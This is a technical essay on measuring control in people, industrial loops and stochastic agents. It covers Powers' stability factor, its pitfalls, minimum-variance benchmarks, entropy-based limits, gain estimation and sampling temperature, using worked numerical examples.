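Marken argues that there is no penalty for testing something that isn't a control system. In his example, tilting the slope under a rolling metal ball changes the ball's acceleration by as much as Newton's laws predict, so the tester concludes that the ball doesn't control its acceleration. But the tester reaches the right conclusion only if they correctly predict the disturbance's effect. Suppose that a puff of air would move a marble 5 cm on a flat table but moves it only 1 cm in a bowl. A tester who didn't account for the bowl would calculate an expected variance 25 times the observed one and an *S* of −4, which is within Powers' range for practised human subjects.

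Marken's rule excludes this case because he requires the tester to trace the lack of effect to the system's actions, and nothing here is acting. The rule is harder to apply if a person is also steadying the marble, since the person and the bowl both oppose the disturbance. The tester can solve this by measuring the expected effect instead of calculating it, disturbing the marble in its bowl while the person keeps their hands off. The measured effect is 1 cm, and *S* then includes only what the person adds.

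A weak disturbance can make a controlled variable look uncontrolled. If a subject's hand tremor moves the cursor with ten times the variance of the disturbance, even someone who cancels the disturbance perfectly gets an *S* of about −0.1, by the same arithmetic as for deliberate movement. People may also ignore errors too small to bother them, in which case the tester would miss control that a larger disturbance would have revealed.

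The stability factor can mislead when the disturbance is too strong for the system to cancel. Suppose the disturbance is a sine wave and the stick reaches its stop when the disturbance is at half its peak. A subject who cancels everything within reach has perfect control for a third of the run and cannot maintain control for the rest, but the resulting *S* of about −1.8 suggests mediocre control. Testing several disturbance strengths shows where control breaks down.

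Engineers who monitor industrial controllers have the same problem when a valve is fully open. Harris and Seppala, in *Recent Developments in Controller Performance Monitoring and Assessment Techniques*, recommend recording when such limits are in force, because the usual equations for the loop don't apply then. For some controllers, they also suggest measuring the error from the nearest value the system could reach instead of from the target. In a tracking run, one could calculate *S* only for the periods when the stick was away from its stop.

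The stability factor can mislead when several systems act on the same variable. Suppose Ann and Ben each have a mouse that moves the same cursor. Ann waves hers about with her eyes closed, while Ben keeps the cursor still by cancelling both her movements and the computer's disturbance. A tester who studies Ann adds the variance of her movements to that of the disturbance and gets a large expected variance. Because the cursor is steady, *S* is strongly negative, as if Ann were controlling it. Counting Ben's movements as part of the disturbance doesn't help, because the total disturbance then mirrors Ann's movements, and the tester can't tell from the correlation that Ben is following her rather than the reverse.

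The computer's disturbance can tell Ann and Ben apart, because neither person can influence it. Only Ben's movements correlate with it. Disconnecting each mouse in turn gives the same answer, as does hiding the cursor from each person.

If two people are controlling the cursor but want it in different places, it can settle at a position that neither wants. Suppose Ann wants it at 0 and Ben at 10, and both respond in proportion to the error with a gain of 10. The cursor stays at about 4.8, with Ann pushing it down by 48 units and Ben pushing it up by 52. It resists disturbances as well as it would under one controller with a gain of 20, and a tester who didn't know there were two people would mistake 4.8 for the reference value.

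### Comparison with the best possible control

Even without any of these problems, *S* doesn't show whether better control was possible. Engineers who run chemical plants and paper mills need to know whether it is, because retuning a controller that is already doing as well as it can wastes time. They also have too many controllers to examine by hand. According to *Control System Performance Monitoring* (Dumont, Kammer and colleagues, 2002), a typical plant has 2,000 to 4,000 control loops, and an average engineer is responsible for 400, each of which takes about two hours to check manually.

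Their usual benchmark comes from Harris (1989), in *Assessment of control loop performance*, and depends on the delay in the loop. Suppose that a heater takes three readings to have any effect on a temperature. Nothing the controller does now can cancel a disturbance that arrives during those three readings, so some variance is unavoidable. To calculate it, one writes the variable as a sum of random shocks, each with variance σ². A shock has a weight of 1 when it arrives and weights ψ₁, ψ₂ and so on at later readings. If the delay is *b* readings, the smallest possible variance is

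*Vmin* = (1 + ψ₁² + … + ψ²*b*₋₁) σ²

If every shock has a variance of 1 and would persist indefinitely without correction, all the weights within the delay are 1, so the minimum variance for a delay of three readings is 3. An observed variance of 12 would be four times the minimum. Engineers often convert this ratio to a scale from 0 to 1, using 1 − *Vmin* / *Vobs*, where 0 is the best possible control. The heater would score 0.75.

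Harris showed how to estimate the minimum without experimenting on the plant. No feedback controller can change a shock's effect before the first correction arrives, so the weights within the delay are the same under any feedback controller. The engineer needs only the delay and a record of the variable during normal operation. A model fitted to this record predicts each reading from the earlier ones. Its prediction errors are estimates of the shocks, and the model gives the weights. As a quick check, if the controller has achieved the best possible control, readings separated by the delay or more are uncorrelated, because anything predictable that far ahead could have been removed.

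The same reasoning limits the *S* that a person can achieve, even one who has no tremor and can work out the disturbance from the cursor and their own movements. If that person has a delay of 0.2 seconds, and the disturbance comes from the simplest kind of smoothing filter with a bandwidth of 0.2 Hz, 40% of the disturbance's variance is unpredictable 0.2 seconds ahead and the best possible *S* is about −1.0. Reaching −4 would require a delay of about 0.03 seconds, which is far too short for a person to respond to something they see. Powers' subjects scored −4 to −9, so his filter must have smoothed the random numbers more thoroughly. Passing the numbers through the simple filter twice leaves only 1.5% of the variance unpredictable and moves the limit to about −11.

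An *S* of −1 could therefore be excellent in one laboratory and poor in another. However, the limit is sensitive to the delay. With the double filter, it is about −16 for a delay of 0.15 seconds and −8 for 0.25 seconds.

Dumont and colleagues consider comparison with the minimum generally too pessimistic because it ignores the existing controller's design and the limits on its actions. Harris and Seppala add that a controller built to reach the minimum may make unacceptably large adjustments and perform badly if its model of the process is inaccurate. One modified benchmark lets the error fade gradually after the delay instead of disappearing at once. If the error halves at each reading, the benchmark for the heater rises from 3 to 3.33.

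Oscillation, often caused by sticking valves or poor tuning, also invalidates the index, so engineers have to check for it first. Compressing archived data can distort the measurement too. In an example from Dumont and colleagues, compression raised the variance of a loop's error from 32 to 54, although the loop hadn't changed. The same proportional increase in variance would turn an *S* of −4 into −2.9.

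The benchmark doesn't replace *S*, because a system that does nothing can get a perfect score. If the disturbance at each reading is unrelated to the one before, no controller with a delay can reduce the variance below its uncontrolled level. A person who never moves the stick then does as well as the best possible controller, with an *S* of 0.

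## What variance should be expected of an agent whose actions are discrete and random?

An agent that must pick an action at every step can't stop acting, so its expected variance depends on what we assume it would do if it weren't controlling the variable. In an example small enough to work by hand, three reasonable assumptions give the same agent an *S* of −1.9, −3.1 or −6.1.

### A random agent on a line

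A position *x* starts at 0. At each step the agent adds +1 or −1 to it. A disturbance also adds +1 or −1, each with a probability of 0.1, and otherwise adds nothing. The agent picks +1 with probability

(1 − *x*/4) / 2

At 0 the agent is equally likely to move up or down. At 2 it moves up a quarter of the time and down three quarters of the time, and at 4 it always moves down. Its average action is −*x*/4, so on average it corrects a quarter of the error at each step, although a single action may go the wrong way.

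To find the variance of *x*, compare the average of *x*² before and after a step. Write *a* for the action and *w* for the disturbance at that step. The new position is *x* + *a* + *w*, and its square is *x*² + *a*² + *w*² plus 2*xa*, 2*xw* and 2*aw*. The disturbance is unrelated to the position and the action, so the two products containing *w* average zero. The square of the action is always 1, and *w*² averages 0.2. Since *a* averages −*x*/4, the term 2*xa* averages minus half the variance. If *V* is the variance before the step, then

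new *V* = *V* − *V*/2 + 1 + 0.2

The variance stops changing when *V*/2 is 1.2, so it settles at 2.4. It gets there quickly, because each step halves the remaining difference.

The formula for the agent's choice gives a negative probability of +1 at *x* = 5, which *x* can reach from 3 if the agent and the disturbance both move up. If the agent always moves down at 5, the steady variance is 2.406. The difference is too small to affect what follows.

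The random part of the agent's actions accounts for about 1.9 of the variance of 2.4, and the disturbance for 0.5. An agent that always stepped towards 0, and tossed a coin only when at 0, would have a variance of 0.7.

### Three baselines

Suppose the agent runs many episodes of 100 steps, and the tester takes the variance of *x* across episodes at the last step.

| Baseline | What replaces the agent's control | Expected variance | Ratio to 2.4 | *S* |
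|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | Nothing | 20 | 8.3 | −1.9 |
| Replay | The agent's actions from another episode | 40.8 | 17 | −3.1 |
| Blind | A coin toss at every step | 120 | 50 | −6.1 |

With no action, only the disturbance moves *x*. Each step adds 0.2 to the variance, for a total of 20 after 100 steps. Marken's stability ratio uses this variance as its baseline, so the ratio shows whether the agent makes the position steadier than it would be without an agent. The agent can't produce this baseline itself because standing still isn't one of its actions, so the tester has to remove it from the environment or calculate what the environment would do alone.

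The replay baseline pairs the actions recorded in one episode with the disturbances of another. The total disturbance *d* has a variance of 20, as before. The output effect *o* is the total of the agent's actions, which equals *x* − *d*, so its variance is the variance of *x* plus that of *d*, minus twice their covariance. *x* and *d* covary because the agent has not yet corrected the most recent disturbances. On each step the agent removes a quarter of the covariance and the new disturbance adds 0.2, so it settles at 0.8. The variance of *o* is therefore 2.4 + 20 − 1.6 = 20.8, and the expected variance is 20.8 + 20 = 40.8.

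Only this baseline matches Powers' definition, and it answers the question of whether the actions depend on the disturbance.

The blind baseline replaces the agent with one that ignores the position and chooses +1 or −1 with equal probability. Its actions contribute a variance of 100, and the disturbance adds 20. Comparing the agent with this baseline shows how much the agent gains by looking at the position, and is similar to comparing it with an untrained agent that has no preference between its actions.

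The blind baseline is much larger than the replay baseline because the agent's recorded actions partly cancel out. After several steps up in a row, the agent tends to step down. The sum of its 100 actions therefore has a variance of 20.8, compared with 100 for 100 coin tosses. Replaying the actions in their original order preserves this cancellation, so a comparison with the replay baseline leaves out its contribution to control.

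With no disturbance, the steady variance of the agent's position is 2. The blind baseline is 100, so the ratio is still 50 and *S* is still −6.1. The replay baseline is 2, so *S* is 0. A tester who used only the blind baseline could not tell an agent that opposes disturbances from one that only undoes its own random steps, so the replay baseline is the right one for the test for the controlled variable. The blind baseline is still useful for judging whether training achieved anything.

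All three calculations assume that the effects add up. In a maze, an action recorded in one place may run into a wall in another, so Powers' sum of two variances no longer predicts what would happen. The tester has to rerun the environment with the recorded actions and fresh disturbances, and specify what happens when a recorded action is impossible.

### The horizon

The position accumulates every change, so without control its variance keeps growing as the episode goes on. With the agent in control, the variance stays at 2.4. Every version of *S* therefore makes control look stronger in a longer episode, although the agent behaves the same way throughout.

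| Step | Agent's variance | No-action variance | *S*, no action | *S*, replay | *S*, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 1 | +0.3 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| 12 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0 | −0.5 | −1.4 |
| 100 | 2.4 | 20 | −1.9 | −3.1 | −6.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 200 | −8.1 | −11.9 | −21.4 |

At 1,000 steps the no-action ratio is 83, ten times the ratio at 100. Before step 12, the agent does worse than it would by doing nothing. After one step its position has a variance of 1.2, compared with 0.2 if it had not acted, because it has made a random move and had no error to correct. The measure is correct here, since an agent that must move at every step makes a barely disturbed variable less steady. A test with only ten-step episodes would correctly show this.

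The replay value is never positive for this agent. It is exactly 0 at step 1, because the agent chooses that action before it can see any disturbance, and the value becomes more negative as the agent has more to respond to.

Values of *S* for two agents are therefore comparable only at the same step and under the same disturbance. The number of steps after which an agent starts to do better than no control doesn't depend on the horizon. For this agent it is 12, the steady variance divided by the 0.2 that the disturbance adds at each step. For the agent that always steps towards 0, it is three and a half. This number exists only if the uncontrolled variable keeps drifting. The temperature of a room that loses heat to the outside, for instance, strays only a limited amount from the outdoor temperature, so both the expected variance and *S* level off.

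Powers measured variance over time within a single run, around the run's own mean. An accumulating variable such as a random walk strays less from its own average than from its starting point. Over a 100-step run, its variance around that average is only about a sixth of the variance at the last step across many runs. For the same agent, the average variances within a 100-step run are 4.8 for the output effect, 3.3 for the disturbance and 2.2 for the position. The ratio of expected to observed variance is 3.7, and *S* is −0.9 instead of −3.1. Within a run of 1,000 steps, *S* would be −4.4. A comparison with Powers' practised subjects, whose *S* ranged from −4 to −9, has to use the within-run figure, which still depends on the length of the run.

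### The same idea in studies of movement

Researchers who study human movement independently arrived at something like the replay baseline. Several joints together determine where a hand ends up, so an error at one joint can compensate for an error at another. According to *Directionality in distribution and temporal structure of variability in skill acquisition*, Stimpel reported in 1933 that people threw more precisely than expected from the variability of the separate release variables. This comparison has the same form as Powers', with the release variables in place of the output effect and the disturbance.

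The modern method creates surrogate data, which are artificial data in which the parts vary as much as before but no longer compensate for one another. *Consistent Hand Dynamics Are Achieved by Controlling Variabilities Among Joint Movements* does this for baseball pitchers. For each pitcher, the researchers took ten successful throws, combined the shoulder movement of one with the elbow movement of another and so on, then calculated how the hand would have moved. *Physical Demand but Not Dexterity Is Associated with Motor Flexibility*, a study of rapid reaching, does this more directly by keeping each joint's variance and setting the covariances between joints to zero. Applied to an output effect and a disturbance instead of joints, this step turns the observed variance into Powers' expected variance, because it removes only the covariance.

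These methods also require a decision about what counts as one part. In the pitching study, the researchers kept the three rotations of each joint together, so shuffling preserved any compensation among them. For the worked agent, treating the whole sequence of actions as one part gives the replay baseline, with an expected variance of 40.8. Picking each of the 100 actions from a different episode also breaks up the sequence and gives 120, the same as for a blind agent. The tester must therefore report what was shuffled as one part.

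*Coordinate Dependence of Variability Analysis* warns that results based on covariances can change with the coordinates used to describe the movement. Powers avoids this problem by converting both parts into units of the variable before adding them. An experimenter who compares joint angles has no equally natural choice of units.

A surrogate can also represent a specific rival strategy. Dingwell, John and Cusumano (2010), in *Do Humans Optimally Exploit Redundancy to Control Step Variability in Walking?*, asked how people regulate their walking on a treadmill, where the only real requirement is to stay on the belt. Many combinations of stride length and stride time match the belt's speed. The researchers created three surrogate data sets, each based on a strategy that ignores speed. In one, the walker keeps stride length and stride time close to fixed values without adjusting either to the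 other. None of the three matched the human data. People's strides varied far more among combinations that preserve the speed than in ways that change it, and people corrected an error in speed at the next stride, usually by slightly too much.

They did not correct their position on the belt in the same way. Position is the running total of each stride's displacement, just as *x* is the running total of the agent's moves and the disturbances. It drifted almost like a random walk, although most people stayed within about the middle third of the belt. Dingwell and Cusumano (2015), in *Identifying Stride-To-Stride Control Strategies in Human Treadmill Walking*, later simulated one walker who keeps a constant speed and another who keeps a constant position. Both must match the belt's speed to stay on it, so they behave identically on average, but their strides fluctuate differently. People resembled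 the walker who keeps a constant speed, and they showed no sign of waiting until they neared the end of the belt to correct their position.

The agent on the line does the opposite. Its movement in one step, *a* + *w*, has a variance of 1.2. The expected variance under replay is also 1.2, with 1 from the action and 0.2 from the disturbance. *S* is therefore 0 for the size of each movement, but −3.1 for the position at step 100. A tester should calculate *S* for both the total and the change at each step of an accumulating variable, because control of one doesn't imply control of the other.

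### Variables without a variance

Some candidate variables have no variance, such as which room a robot is in or which file a program has open. One could number the rooms, but the variance would then depend on the numbering. Entropy, which needs only the probability of each value, can take its place:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

The measure of control is then the expected entropy minus the observed entropy. For a variable with a bell-shaped distribution, this equals the measure of stability in bits.

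Suppose a robot belongs in the kitchen, one of eight rooms, but visitors keep pushing it into other rooms. If it would be equally likely to be in any room without control, the expected entropy is 3 bits. If it is actually in the kitchen 90% of the time and spends the rest equally in the other seven rooms, the observed entropy is 0.75 bits, a reduction of 2.25 bits.

Entropy, like variance, ignores the reference value, so a robot that spent 90% of its time stuck in a cupboard would get the same score. Unlike variance, it also ignores distance, so being in the room next to the kitchen counts the same as being at the far end of the building. The replay baseline also needs more care, because one can't add an action like "turn left" to a disturbance like a visitor pushing the robot into the hall. One has to rerun the recorded actions in the actual building or in a simulation of it.

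Estimating entropy also requires a lot of data. With 20 episodes, the estimate can't exceed log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits, even if the program could have opened any of 1,000 files and the true entropy is close to 10 bits. The shortfall is larger for the expected entropy than for the observed entropy, because an uncontrolled variable spreads over more values. Too few episodes therefore make control look weaker than it is.

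The same problem affects a study that used entropy to measure skill. In *Skilled motor control implies a low entropy of states*, Catenacci Volpi, Greaves and colleagues (2021) asked 36 people to swing up a simulated pendulum and balance it upright. The controls were discrete, as in the example: at each moment a person could push left, push right or do nothing. Everyone spent two minutes on each of eight pendulum lengths, and shorter pendulums were harder. The researchers compared two ideas about skill. One was that practice turns actions into routine, so skilled people should vary their actions less. The other was Powers's view that people control what they perceive, so skilled people should hold the pendulum's state steady and vary their actions as much as that requires.

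The results favoured Powers. Across all trials, the score had a rank correlation of −.982 with the entropy of the pendulum's states and +.944 with the entropy of the actions given the state. But the score penalised every moment the pendulum spent away from the balanced position, so it was bound to correlate strongly with the entropy of the states. Catenacci Volpi and colleagues also pooled all eight pendulum lengths, so part of both correlations may reflect the difference between easy and hard pendulums.

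The figure for actions has another weakness. The researchers calculated it by dividing the possible angles and speeds into 72,000 cells, but each trial gave only 7,161 readings. A cell with only one reading adds nothing to the entropy of the actions, because it contains only one action. When someone balances the pendulum well, it stays in a few cells, which collect many readings each. When it swings about, the readings are spread thinly over many cells. The better balancer would therefore appear to have more varied actions even if both people pressed keys at random.

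In the line example, the agent with less random actions has better control. The original agent's choice of action at a given position has an average entropy of 0.88 bits, and its variance is 2.4. For the agent that always steps towards 0, the entropy is 0.45 bits and the variance is 0.7. Varied actions may be necessary to oppose a varied disturbance, but choosing randomly at a given position doesn't help the agent in this example.

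### A limit on what feedback can do

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved in 2000 that the information a controller gathers limits how much it can reduce entropy. Let *X* be the state of the variable before the controller acts and *C* the action it chooses. The limit for one action is

Δ*H*closed ≤ Δ*H*open + *I*(*X*; *C*)

Δ*H*closed is the reduction in entropy when the choice of action can depend on the state. Δ*H*open is the largest reduction that any of the same actions could achieve if the choice did not depend on the state. *I*(*X*; *C*) is the mutual information between the state and the action. Each bit of this information allows at most one bit of reduction beyond Δ*H*open.

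One example is a light switch that is equally likely to be up or down. The controller can either leave it alone or flip it. After either action, the switch is still equally likely to be up or down, so Δ*H*open is 0. A controller that sees the switch can flip it only when it is up, so that it always ends down. This controller uses one bit of information to remove one bit of uncertainty.

*Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, by Touchette and Lloyd, includes a controller whose sensor sometimes gives the wrong reading. If the sensor is wrong 10% of the time, the switch ends up in the wrong position 10% of the time, which leaves 0.47 bits of entropy. The sensor has supplied 0.53 bits of information and the controller has removed the same amount of entropy, so it still reaches the limit. If the sensor were always wrong, the switch would always end up in the wrong position,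 but the entropy would be 0, so control would be perfect by this measure.

Choosing actions at random without observing the state can increase entropy. Suppose the switch is up only 20% of the time, so its entropy is 0.72 bits. Tossing a coin to decide whether to flip it makes both positions equally likely and raises the entropy to 1 bit. Touchette and Lloyd prove that without information about the state, no random mixture of actions can reduce entropy more than the best single action. A blind agent that chooses randomly among several actions is therefore often a much worse baseline than a well-chosen fixed action.

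In the longer paper, Touchette and Lloyd define Δ*H*open as the largest reduction in entropy from *any* starting distribution, not only the variable's actual one. A small example shows why. Suppose that a trolley is equally likely to be in any of four rooms, so its entropy is 2 bits. One button brings it to room 1 if it is in room 1 or 2, and otherwise does nothing. A second button brings it to room 1 if it is in room 3 or 4, but moves it from room 1 to 3 or from room 2 to 4. Pressing either button without knowing where the trolley is leaves it in room 1 half of the time and in each of two other rooms a quarter of the time, which reduces the entropy by half a bit. A controller that knows only whether the trolley is in the first two rooms or the last two has one bit of information, so it can press the right button every time and remove all 2 bits. If Δ*H*open were the half bit above, the limit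 would be only 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 bits. But if the trolley were known to be in room 1 or 2, the first button alone would remove a full bit. Δ*H*open is therefore 1 bit, and the limit is 2 bits, which the controller reaches exactly.

The limit also provides a test for feedback. If entropy falls by more than any action could achieve blindly, the controller must have used information about the state, at least as much as the difference. A smaller or equal fall is not evidence of feedback. For example, a program that always opens the same file reduces the entropy of "which file is open" to 0 without checking which file was open before.

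In the line example, the agent's moves only shift the position up or down, and the disturbance can only add uncertainty, so Δ*H*open is at best 0. The agent's action has an entropy of 1 bit, like a coin toss, but only 0.88 bits given the position, so it carries about 0.12 bits of information about the position. Feedback can therefore remove at most 0.12 bits of entropy per step. Once the variance has settled, the entropy no longer falls, and the information offsets the uncertainty that the disturbance and the agent's own random moves keep adding. The agent that always steps towards 0 holds the position much more tightly, and its action carries 0.55 bits.

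More information doesn't guarantee a better result, because the controller also has to use it well. In another of Touchette and Lloyd's examples, a controller measures a position with an error as variable as the position itself, which gives it half a bit of information. If it subtracts the whole measurement, the remaining position is the sensor's error, which varies as much as the original position did. If it subtracts half the measurement, the variance halves, which is the full reduction that half a bit allows. The person with poor eyesight in the tracking model, who closes only half of the gap at each step, is making the same adjustment.

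The limit covers only one action, but an agent acts repeatedly, and its earlier actions already carry information about where the variable is. Touchette and Lloyd therefore propose a version for repeated control that counts only the information not already provided by the history of control. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) reports an analogous result for the physical entropy of a system under repeated feedback. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) notes that Delvenne and Sandberg have extended the analysis from entropy to convex cost functions, such as the squared distance from a target. Such a limit can treat a small error as better than a large one, which entropy cannot do.

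## How can gain and correlation be measured when each action is a random draw?

On average, the agent on the line removes a quarter of the remaining error at each step, so its *effective gain* is 0.25 per step. A displacement of 4 units shrinks on average to 3 after one step and 2.25 after two, and halves in about 2.4 steps.

Position explains only 15% of the variance of single actions, and the rest is chance. The actions have a variance of 1, and the average action at each position has a variance of 2.4/16, or 0.15. Control still holds because a bad draw changes the position, and the agent responds to that change as it would to one caused by the disturbance.

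### Recovering the gain by regression

A tester who has only the records can estimate the gain by regressing each action on the position just before it. For this agent the slope is −0.25, with a standard error of about 0.06 for 100 steps and 0.02 for 1,000, so a few episodes are enough to measure the gain even though most of each action is random.

A tester can easily pair each action with the position just after it by mistake, which gives a slope of +0.17, as if the agent were pushing itself away from zero. The later position already includes the action, and this overlap creates more shared variance than the agent's response does. Dividing a person's hand movement by the cursor's movement goes wrong for the same reason. When an agent observes and then acts, the tester can avoid the error if the log records which observation came before each action.

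The tester could also regress the *change* of position on position. The regression slope is again −0.25 here, but it measures the whole loop, not just the agent. If the line the agent moves along ran downhill towards zero from both sides, even a blind agent would tend to return, and this second regression would attribute that effect to the agent. The two regressions also differ when an action moves the position by something other than one unit. If each unit of action moves the position two units and the agent's action averages −*x*/4, the agent removes on average 2 × 1/4, or half, of the error at each step. Powers called this product *UV*.

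Estimates from short runs exaggerate the gain. A blind agent that tosses a coin at every step has a true gain of zero. But if we regress its change in position on its position within one 100-step run, and estimate the centre from the same run, the apparent gain averages about 0.05 and exceeds 0.14 in one run in twenty. The estimated centre lies in the middle of wherever the position happened to go, so the position seems to turn back towards it. Pooling many episodes and measuring every position from the known starting point removes most of this effect.

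If the system being tested is a program, the tester can often avoid sampling noise by computing the average action directly from the policy's probabilities. Doing this at a few positions gives the gain without regression.

A fitted gain is more useful if it also predicts results it was not fitted to. With a gain of 0.25, a steady push of 0.1 units per step should hold the position at an average of 0.4, where the average action of −0.1 balances the push. A steady push of 0.5 should hold it at about 2. The gain is a rate, like the 8.64 per second that Bourbon and Powers fitted to a person, so the loop gain depends on how fast the disturbance changes. The loop gain is about 4 for a push that swings back and forth every 100 steps and about 1 for one that swings every 25 steps, and the agent can do little about faster swings.

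In this example the slope and the variance are not independent evidence. The variance of the position stops changing when the average of *xa*, the position times the next action, is −0.6, half of the 1.2 that each step's action and disturbance add. This holds for every way of choosing between +1 and −1 that keeps the position from wandering off. Dividing by the variance *V* gives the size of the slope:

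effective gain = 0.6 / *V*

For *V* = 2.4 the result is 0.25. If a tester's regression disagrees with this formula, probably either the records were paired wrongly or the environment has an effect that the model omits.

### Single steps and running totals

The correlation between a disturbance and the agent's next action is only −0.11, because a disturbance of one unit changes the average next action by a quarter of a unit, which is small compared with the action's random variation. With 100 steps, chance correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.1, so a tester would need more than 300 steps to be reasonably sure that a correlation of −0.11 was not due to chance. The correlation between a disturbance and the action at the *same* step is exactly zero, because the agent has not seen the disturbance yet.

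The agent spreads its response to a push over many steps. On average, it opposes a one-unit push with 0.25 of a unit at the first step after the push, 0.19 at the second and 0.14 at the third. The series adds up to 1, so the agent eventually cancels the whole push, but no single action makes much of the correction.

Summing the disturbances and the actions combines corrections that are spread over many steps. Over 100 steps, the correlation across episodes between the summed disturbance *d* and the summed actions *o* is −0.94, so the summed disturbance accounts for 89% of the variance of the summed actions. With the same policy and data, a single disturbance accounts for about 1% of the variance of the next action.

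| Step | *d* and *o* | *x* and *d* | *x* and *o* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| 10 | −0.52 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| 100 | −0.94 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | −0.99 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

By step 100 the agent shows roughly the pattern that Powers and Kennaway found in tracking. The position still correlates more with the agent's output than with the disturbance, since most of the remaining movement comes from the agent's own draws. Like the stability factor, the correlations also depend on the length of the episode. For the same agent, the correlation between output and disturbance is −0.52 after ten steps and −0.99 after a thousand.

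So the tester should correlate accumulated effects rather than single steps, but should not compare the running totals step by step through a single episode. Two unrelated running totals often drift together or apart for a long time. In long runs, the chance correlation between two independent random walks has a standard deviation of about 0.49, so a blind agent could easily show a correlation of −0.7 between its total and the disturbance's. The −0.94 avoids this problem because it uses one pair of totals from each of many independent episodes. A tester with only one long run can cut it into blocks and correlate the summed actions with the summed disturbances across blocks. Blocks of 100 steps give −0.89, slightly weaker because the position at the start of a block is no longer exactly zero.

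### Sampling temperature sets the gain

Most trained policies with a short list of actions score each action and convert the scores to probabilities with the *softmax* function, which divides each score by a number called the temperature, exponentiates the results and scales them to add up to 1. Whoever runs the agent can change the temperature without further training. Lowering it makes the highest-scoring action more likely, and raising it makes the probabilities more even.

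Suppose that the score for moving up is −*βx* and the score for moving down is *βx*, where *β* is a constant fixed by training. At temperature *τ* the average action is

−tanh(*βx*/*τ*)

The function tanh is almost a straight line near zero and flattens out at ±1 for large inputs. When *x* is near zero, the average action is about −(*β*/*τ*)*x*, so the gain is *β*/*τ* and halving the temperature doubles it. The next table uses *β* = 0.25 and the same disturbance as before.

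| Temperature | Gain near zero | Slope fitted to the run | Variance of *x* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 1.6 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.61 | 1.0 |
| Always the likeliest action | Unlimited | 0.86 | 0.7 |

The scores, and so everything the agent learned, are identical in all four rows. But at step 100, the stability factor with the no-action baseline is −1.7 in the first row and −4.3 in the last. A measurement of how strongly an agent controls something should therefore be reported with the sampling temperature, just as a stability factor should be reported with its baseline.

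The fitted slope is smaller than the gain near zero because the position spends part of its time where tanh has started to flatten. Logistic regression avoids this by fitting the log-odds of moving up, which for a softmax policy are exactly −2*βx*/*τ* and so linear in *x*. Both methods can recover only the ratio of *β* to *τ*. An agent with weak preferences and a low temperature can act exactly like one with strong preferences and a high temperature, so the tester has to know the temperature to work out how strong the preferences are.

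Always taking the most likely action produces the agent that always steps towards zero and tosses a coin only when it is there. This agent works as an on–off switch, like a simple thermostat, and has no fixed gain because its correction is one unit whether the error is 1 or 10. Engineers use a *describing function* for such switches, which gives the gain of the proportional controller that would respond most similarly to a swing of a particular size. For a switch with outputs of +1 and −1 and a sine-shaped error of amplitude *A*, this gain is 4/(π*A*), which is 0.64 for an amplitude of 2 and 0.13 for an amplitude of 10. The 0.86 in the table therefore applies only to the small errors that this disturbance produces, and testing with pushes ten times as large would give a much lower figure.

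The sampled agents weaken in the same way once the error is large, since they can move only one unit per step. At an error of 10, the agent at temperature 1 moves towards zero almost every time, so it behaves almost exactly like the switch, but the two differ near the reference value. Larger disturbances make the agents look alike, which is a reason to test with small ones as well.

### A loop that takes turns

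If a lower temperature means better control, it seems that more gain is always better. But too much gain makes a loop unstable if system and environment take turns, and Powers worked out the limit in the 1978 paper. With a reference value of zero, a loop gain of *G* and a constant disturbance *d*, the output moves a fraction *K* of the way to its newly computed value at each turn:

new *o* = *o* + *K*(−*Gv* − *o*), with *v* = *o* + *d*

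If *K* is 1, the output moves in one step to the full value set by the gain and the error. With a gain *G* of 30 and a disturbance of 10, the first output is −300, which puts the variable at −290, and the next output is 8,700. The loop settles only if *G* is below 1, and a gain that low is too weak for good control.

With a smaller *K*, the distance from the steady state is multiplied by 1 − *K*(1 + *G*) at each turn. The best choice makes this factor zero:

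best *K* = 1/(1 + *G*)

For a gain of 30 this is 1/31, or about 0.032. The first output is then −300/31, or −9.7, and the variable settles at 0.3 in a single turn. With a smaller *K* the output gradually approaches the same value. With a somewhat larger *K* it overshoots and alternates around that value. At 2/31, twice the best *K*, it alternates forever, and above that it diverges.

The slowing factor in *DEMO2* is 1 divided by *K*. Powers warns there that the alternation is an artefact of the calculation and means nothing about the person being modelled, whose hand and eye work continuously. His remedy is to make each computing cycle stand for a shorter time. The warning does not apply to a trained agent if the environment really waits for its next action, because the turns are then part of the system and an oscillation in the records is an oscillation of the agent.

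The limit's effect on such an agent depends on what its actions do. Suppose the agent sets a lamp's brightness afresh at each step, and the light in the room is the lamp plus the daylight. If the policy responds in proportion to the light it currently sees and has no record of its last setting, it behaves like a loop with *K* = 1. Its gain has to stay below 1, so it will cancel less than half of a lasting change in daylight. To cancel more, the agent needs to observe its previous setting or have a memory.

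On the line, each action adds to the earlier ones, so the environment stores their sum. This corresponds to a very large *G* with a very small *K*, and only their product matters. If the agent could move by any amount, an average gain of 1 per step would remove an error at once, a gain between 1 and 2 would overshoot but settle, and a gain above 2 would diverge. Delay lowers this limit to 1 when the observation is one step old and to about 0.62 when it is two steps old. With a one-step-old observation, the quickest return without overshoot needs a gain of 0.25, which happens to be the example agent's gain.

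An agent limited to moves of one unit can't diverge, because its correction never exceeds one unit. Too much gain makes it hop back and forth instead. The agent that always takes the most likely action hops between zero and its neighbours even without a disturbance. This hopping alone gives its position a variance of 0.5, which is most of the 0.7 in the table.

Deciding less often raises the gain per decision. Many set-ups make an agent repeat each chosen action for several steps before it observes again. If the example agent keeps its probabilities but repeats each action four times, a single decision moves the position by 4 units, and the gain per decision rises from 0.25 to 1. The average error then disappears after one decision, but each random draw is also four times as large, and the variance at the moments of decision rises from 2.4 to at least 8.4. The stability factor reflects this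 extra variance, but a gain measured from averages doesn't.

### When only the timing responds

In all of these agents, the probability of each direction depends on the position, but some systems control a variable even though the direction they take is completely random. The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims in nearly straight runs, interrupted by tumbles that point it in a new direction. According to *Run-and-tumble particles learning chemotaxis*, runs last one second on average and tumbles a tenth of a second in a uniform liquid, and both durations are random. As the cell swims, it detects whether the concentration of food is rising or falling. When the concentration is rising, the cell postpones its next tumble, so runs in the preferred direction last longer and the cell moves towards the source.

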